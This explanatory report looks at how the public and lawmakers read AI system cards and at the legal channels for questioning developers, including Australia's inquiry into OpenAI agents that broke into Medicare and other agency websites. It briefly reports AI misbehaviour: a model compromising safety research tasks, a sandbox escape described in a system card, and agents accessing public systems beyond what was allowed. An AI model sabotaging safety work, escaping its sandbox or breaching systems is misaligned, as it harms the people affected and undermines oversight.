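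The word "inconclusive" can similarly lead readers who see only the verdict to think that a test found nothing. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 trained without refusals could run an online influence campaign, and the model scored within the range associated with a company threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic had fair reasons to call the result inconclusive, because the test appears too easy to separate capable models and used simulated people as targets.

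### What experts find in the cards

Experts have the most to gain from comparing system cards, because they can notice when a developer leaves out something it used to disclose. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It reports that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about test material in its training data, and that outsiders could not reproduce several of its strongest benchmark results.

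They also pointed to tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which Anthropic reported in the card, where Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The researchers considered this the clearest case of the card presenting the model better than the evidence showed, because Anthropic had put the result "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". They saw comparable regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5, so they did not think the problem was limited to Anthropic.

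Simula's article leaves out the underlying rates. Seven times a very small rate may still be small, so a journalist who repeated the figure could frighten readers more than the evidence warrants. People who explain a card to the public can also omit essential facts.

Expertise can't make up for weak tests. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) interviewed people who build safety benchmarks and found that they did not use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. One interviewee had often found published benchmarks "quite lacking".

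The format of the documents slows comparison for everyone. Most system cards are PDFs or web pages that software can't easily search field by field, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025). Mamirov and colleagues propose that developers report the same 20 to 30 essential facts about every high-impact model in a form that computers can read. Until something like that exists, policymakers must rely on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "a patchwork of benchmarks and sources".

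### Lawmakers and the people who advise them

Surveys of lawmakers mostly measure their opinions about AI rather than their knowledge of it. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous six-question poll that 40 members of the state's General Assembly answered in March. Most said they used AI in their legislative work, and 38% were undecided about whether government should use it more. Among Democrats, 73% wanted federal regulation and 7% wanted state regulation, compared with 28% and 40% of Republicans. These percentages fit a group of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 7% was probably one person. The poll doesn't show how well members understand AI, since undecided members may be well informed and frequent users may never have opened a system card.

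State legislators have few staff to read the disclosures for them. South Dakota has the country's smallest legislative staff, about 60 people who help with research and drafting, according to The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026). Its House alone has 70 members. One of them, Kent Roe, works full-time as a farmland appraiser and increasingly relies on AI to manage his workload.

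Some states set up bodies to study AI, but these don't always include specialists. The Kansas Health Institute's *AI Legislative Advisory Body Evidence Table* (2026) lists a proposed Alaskan task force with seven members, all legislators. They could invite experts to testify, but no expert would help write the conclusions as a member.

Congress is better off because the Congressional Research Service writes briefings for members and the Government Accountability Office can run its own tests, as it did with four chatbots. But in 1995 Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which used to explain technical subjects to it. Merve Hickok told a House committee in March 2023 that the government lacked the expertise to manage AI, as Hickok and Rotenberg recall. There seems to be no public count of committee staff with technical training.

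Outside evaluators know far more but have little time, as METR and Redwood's six days at OpenAI's offices suggest. Mowshowitz complained in his commentary on *Claude Opus 4.6* that outside testers get only days before a release, and that most of the card is Claude evaluating Claude with little human supervision.

Journalists and bloggers therefore do much of the explaining, but their readers still need some background. Mowshowitz's post *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 The System Card* is meant to be broadly readable but assumes some familiarity with system cards. He advises anyone who is confused to ask Fable, Opus or Sol. This is practical, but it means asking a developer's product to explain a developer's documents. METR and Redwood took a similar risk when they relied on Sol to read OpenAI's transcripts.

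Developers write summaries as well. Anthropic has a website with "accessible highlights" of its technical assessments. In the site's table for Claude Opus 4.7, the entry for benchmarked capabilities only refers the reader to Section 8 of the system card.

*AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* (Brooks, Huang and Mace, 2024) proposes a separate plain-language card for officials. NIST would design the template, federal agencies would adapt it, and companies would adopt it voluntarily. The card would cover a model's purpose, data, performance, known limitations, effects on society, and foreign competitors.

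As an example, they rewrote part of Meta's card for Llama 3.1. Their version is easier to follow, but it leaves out the 15 trillion tokens of training data and adds that humans did not manually monitor the base model's training, which is not in the quoted passage from Meta. An official who relied on it could repeat a claim that Meta did not make there.

Their other example shows that plain wording is not enough when a disclosure leaves out an important fact. In 2023 a study found child sexual abuse material in LAION-400M, a public collection of images and captions. The card for a widely downloaded model trained on LAION data warned of "strongly discomforting and disturbing content" but did not mention the study.

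### Vague answers and the fear of misreading

Lawmakers who don't understand the subject may accept vague answers, and developers may hold back details that they expect people to misread. The evidence for both effects is indirect.

Readers need background knowledge to spot some careful wording. To see how little OpenAI's July statement about upcoming releases ruled out, a reader had to know that companies build families of related models. But Representative Casar needed no technical training to notice that OpenAI had skipped some of his questions, and he still didn't get the answers because he lacked the power to make the company give them. Training also wouldn't help a reader work out how much likelier a "low" risk is than a "very low" one. Nobody seems to have compared the answers given to committees that have technical staff with those given to committees that don't.

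The freelancers' errors show that people sometimes misread written policies, and readers can easily mistake a staged test in a system card for a real event. Simon Willison recommended Anthropic's 120-page card for Claude 4 to anyone looking for "enjoyable hard science fiction". A company could reasonably worry about misleading headlines.

Still, developers usually cite competition and security as their reasons for secrecy. Anthropic has also kept publishing material that is easy to sensationalise, such as the sandbox escape in its 5.1 card.

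The reader studies give developers little support for withholding details on these grounds. Prior exposure improved the freelancers' reading, so hiding difficult material would deprive people of practice. Bogucka and colleagues' card included a code that linked to the full report for readers who wanted more detail. A developer could publish a short version that links to its system card in the same way. But if it wrote the short version itself, it would also choose the headline, the part the Simula researchers found misleading.

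## Channels for public questions

People who can't find or understand an answer in a system card can write to the developer, report to a regulator, request government records or go through an elected representative. A channel is more useful if someone must answer by a set deadline and the answer is public. Most channels don't meet all of these conditions. Where a firm deadline exists, it usually applies to a government body, not the developer.

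### Asking the company

California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to include in its transparency report "a mechanism that enables a natural person to communicate with the frontier developer". A general support address would probably satisfy this requirement. A large developer that leaves out the contact details could face a penalty, but the provision does not require any developer to reply to messages.

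A reply could still have legal weight, because the act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to published documents and so arguably covers an email to a member of the public. That is a good reason to ask in writing, but it could also lead a cautious company to send a standard reply or none.

Feedback forms and vulnerability forms don't suit questions about a company's past actions. Feedback forms let users flag a bad response, and companies use them mainly to improve their products. Vulnerability forms are for reporting security flaws. Some developers pay for these reports, so the finder can expect someone to read them, but these developers usually ask the finder to keep quiet until they have fixed the flaw.

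Companies also hold public question sessions. Sam Altman and his colleagues held one on Reddit in August 2025, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5. Many users asked for the return of GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. The answers were public and quick, but the company chose which questions to take, and the request it granted was about a product.

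Organisations that question AI developers and publish the answers have had mixed results. The Midas Project asked Google about Deep Think and published its answer. But most of the companies that the Foundation Model Transparency Index team approached did not complete its questionnaire.

The main exception is in privacy law. People in the EU can ask a company what personal data it holds about them, and the company normally has one month to reply. Californians have a similar right against larger companies, with a 45-day limit. The answer goes only to the person who asked and doesn't cover how the company tests its models.

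### Reporting to a regulator

Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through the same portal that developers use, which is linked from the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page. Cal OES accepts these reports in confidence. The page does not give a reply time or the number of reports received.

Under SB 53, the office "shall" review incident reports from developers but "may" review those from the public. An outsider must also explain why the incident qualifies, which is difficult without knowing what happened inside the company. The yearly summary that starts in 2027 will cover only incidents the office has reviewed. Because the reports are exempt from records requests, outsiders can't tell how often people have used the public reporting channel or what the office did in response.

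The definition of a critical safety incident also excludes most of what people might want to report. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that advocates want a lower threshold that would cover break-ins like those of the summer. In September Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". On 18 November he released an expert panel's recommendations, which included wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline for developers, down from 15 days, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. These changes would give the state more information, but the summary of the recommendations doesn't include a duty to reply to the public.

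People can also complain to California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53. The office doesn't have to act on a complaint or explain why it hasn't, and it wouldn't say whether it was investigating the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation.

The EU's AI Office opened a complaints tool when its enforcement powers began in August 2026. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the procedure. Complainants must give their identity and contact details, describe what happened and name the country. They can write in any official EU language and receive a reference number. The AI Office reviews the complaint confidentially and may forward it to a national authority.

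The tool does not accept complaints about the duties that Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act place on providers of general-purpose models, such as publishing a summary of training content and reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. Someone could therefore use it to complain about an AI product within the AI Office's remit, but not about the company behind the model concealing an incident. Businesses that build on a model have their own channel for complaints under those articles, and insiders have an anonymous one that lets them follow their report's progress, but ordinary residents have neither.

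Complaints can still prompt a public response. In January 2026 the Commission said it was looking "very seriously" at complaints that people were using xAI's Grok to create sexually explicit images of children, according to Vesti.bg's *Разследват за педофилия изкуствения интелект на Мъск*, relaying AFP. A spokesman told reporters that such content was illegal and had no place in Europe. The statement came before the complaints tool existed and was addressed to the press, not to the people who had complained.

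The AI Office can demand answers that a complainant can't. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The replies are confidential, and the Commission has not named the recipients, though its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

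The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. This set could help the public more directly, because the law requires companies to publish these summaries. An author could read one without filing a complaint, although it might not be detailed enough to identify a particular book.

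### Requesting government records

Freedom-of-information laws apply to public bodies, not private companies. A request can therefore cover a developer's emails to a ministry, but not its internal test results unless the developer has given them to the government.

US federal agencies and British public authorities normally have 20 working days to respond to information requests, EU institutions have 15, and Australian agencies have 30 days. All of them can take longer in some circumstances, and American agencies often have large backlogs. All of them can also refuse to release trade secrets or other confidential business information, though the tests differ. In the UK and the EU, a strong public interest can sometimes outweigh a company's commercial interest.

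Australia's industry department published the emails it exchanged with OpenAI between August 2025 and February 2026 (DISR, 2026), an example of what a requester may get. In August 2025, OpenAI told officials in confidence that it was about to open an Australian office and offered to direct journalists to the minister for comment. In December, it sent drafts of its announcements about training Australian workers and a data-centre partnership in Sydney. Officials and the company later arranged a meeting at an AI summit in India.

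The department withheld several whole pages of the correspondence around that meeting, citing exemptions for material given in confidence and for information that would lose commercial value if released. Most of the readable text was about logistics or announcements that OpenAI had since made. The documents show how closely the company and officials coordinated publicity, which isn't clear from the press release, but they contain little about the safety of OpenAI's models.

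One advantage of Australia's system is that agencies normally have to post what they release in a public log. Elsewhere, often only the requester receives the documents and has to publish them for others to see.

Requesters can sue over a refusal, but most people can't afford to. Even when faced with a lawsuit, the US administration withheld key documents about its testing framework.

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so anyone can ask that department for its agreements with developers. The department could refuse on grounds of confidentiality, national security or commercial harm, but it would have to say which exemption it was using, and the requester could complain to the Information Commissioner for free. Someone in the EU can ask the European Commission for documents about a provider and challenge a refusal. Files on frontier developers are difficult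 to get, though, because the Commission can withhold documents to protect commercial interests or an investigation.

### Consultations, petitions and inquiries

Public bodies often ask for comments on a rule or policy. They may have to consider what people send, but they don't usually answer each person. SB 53 includes a limited form of consultation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the act's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. These definitions determine which companies must publish anything. The department must consider input from stakeholders, including academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. The act's list is not exhaustive, so a resident could write in, but the department doesn't have to hold a public consultation.

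The UK government responds to petitions on Parliament's website that reach 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers a debate at 100,000. A petition on a campaign group's site doesn't qualify for either.

*Stop the Stitch Up* (2026), hosted by the Australian campaign group GetUp, was of the second kind. Parliament set up its joint committee on AI on 20 August 2026 and closed submissions on 14 September. The petitioner argued that 16 working days was too short for an inquiry with 14 terms of reference, and asked Kate Chaney, the committee's only independent member, for a longer period. GetUp doesn't record a result. A formal petition to the House of Representatives would not have helped much, because ministers have 90 days to respond. For a petition started six days before the deadline, that period would have ended in December, after the committee's report was due.

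Members of an inquiry can question a company in public, but they don't reply to each submission, so the writer has to look for its effect in their questions or in the final report. At the Australian hearings, Kate Gilchrist of the national broadcaster, the ABC, objected to a reported plan to let AI companies use copyrighted work unless its owner opted out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that she said the broadcaster could not "scour the internet" to opt out on every site.

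The committee's final report makes 46 recommendations, including transparency about training data and new ways to compensate copyright holders. *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, stresses that the recommendations do not change the law. The summary doesn't show that Gilchrist's evidence led to any of them, and many other people argued the same point.

Governments can be slow to respond to inquiries. An earlier Australian inquiry, by a Senate committee, reported in November 2024. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response on 1 April 2026, about 16 months later, although the Senate expects one within three months. The committee also had trouble getting answers from the companies, and complained of "the disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions", according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*.

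### Questions through a representative

A resident can ask a legislator to submit a question for them. British MPs can send written questions to ministers, who usually answer within a week or two. Members of the European Parliament can do the same with the Commission, which is supposed to answer within six weeks. Both parliaments publish the questions and answers. But the answers come from the government or the Commission, which can truthfully say it doesn't hold an AI company's information. Members of Congress have no equivalent procedure and rely on letters, which OpenAI and Anthropic answered only in part.

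Committees can put written questions to companies. In Australia, the committee publishes the answers with the date it received them, so outsiders can see how long each witness took. Several organisations that appeared before the Senate's AI inquiry on 20 and 21 May 2024, including a research institute and an industry association, sent answers by 17 June, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Answers to Questions on Notice*. A wait of four weeks is reasonable, but a resident must first persuade a committee member to ask the question.

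A legislator can also request the government's own documents. Senator Fatima Payman asked for the correspondence about OpenAI's breach of an Australian Medicare portal, and on 23 November the responsible minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a timeline from them. No other channel described here has produced as much detail about a single incident.

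### The channels compared

Where a public body must answer, it can still answer by refusing.

| Channel | Must anyone answer? | By when? | Is the answer public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact address required by SB 53 | No | No deadline | Only if someone publishes it |
| Feedback or vulnerability form | No, unless the company has promised to | Set by the company | Rarely |
| Public question session | No; the company picks the questions | During the session | Yes |
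| Request for one's own personal data | Yes, the company | One month in the EU, 45 days in California | No |
| Public incident report to Cal OES | No | No deadline | No; yearly summary without names from 2027 |
| Complaint to the EU AI Office | It issues a reference number but need not publish a finding | No fixed deadline | No |
| US or UK freedom-of-information request | Yes, the public body | 20 working days | The requester can publish it |
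| EU access-to-documents request | Yes, the institution | 15 working days | The requester can publish it |
| Australian freedom-of-information request | Yes, the agency | 30 days | Usually, in a public log |
| Public consultation | Not individually | Varies | Often, as a summary |
| Petition | Only on some official sites | 90 days in Australia's House of Representatives | Yes, on official sites |
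| Submission to an inquiry | Not individually | When the committee reports | Yes, in the report |
| Written question to a minister or the Commission | Yes | A week or two in the UK, six weeks in the EU | Yes |
| Committee's written question to a company | Expected, but rarely enforced | Set by the committee | Usually |

### Whether an agent reached a public agency's website

A resident who reads about the summer's break-ins may want to know whether a developer's agent got into her local health department's website.

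**California.** She can write to the developer, but it can ignore her. OpenAI may know the answer. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Those notices did not go to the people who use the organisations' websites. A report to Cal OES would probably fall outside the state's definition of an incident.

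Her best option is a records request to the health department. SB 53 exempts reports to Cal OES from records requests, but it doesn't mention an email that a developer sends to another agency. The department must normally say within 10 days whether it has records it can release. It could withhold technical details that would expose a weakness in its systems, but it would have less reason to hide that it had received a warning. If the intruder had taken sensitive personal data, state law would generally require the department to tell the people affected, even without a request.

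The Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI may eventually tell her more, but she has no say in which documents the state asks for.

**The European Union.** She can ask the health department under her country's records law, and the deadline varies by country. The AI Office's complaints tool is poorly suited to her question because it excludes the articles that cover the duty to report serious incidents. She could request the AI Office's documents, but an open investigation gives the Commission a ground for refusing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over break-ins by their agents. Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

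A member of the European Parliament could ask the Commission whether it knows of any break-ins at public agencies. The answer would be published, though the Commission might well decline to discuss the investigation.

In Australia, she could find an answer because OpenAI has published one. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that OpenAI's apology covered Medicare, a crime-mapping tool in New South Wales and a health reporting system in Victoria, and that the company later added a fire-history service run by the New South Wales parks agency. If her health department isn't among the agencies OpenAI named, she has only the two companies' assurances to the inquiry that they knew of no other cases.

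If someone had sent Services Australia, which runs Medicare, a freedom-of-information request before September, its staff could honestly have replied that they had no record of a break-in. OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, four weeks before the company emailed the agency. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of an inbox meant for security tips from the public. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email. In early September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Sam Altman, who didn't mention the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the inquiry that Altman hadn't known about it.

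OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged at the inquiry that they could decide for themselves whether to notify the authorities. On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would require frontier developers to report incidents promptly and proposed a new regulator to enforce this. The committee went into more detail on protecting the information in those reports. It also recommended barring regulators from basing penalties on certain information that companies must hand over, while still letting them investigate independently. Companies might then report more freely. Legislation that the government plans for 2027 would determine whether residents could read any of the reports.
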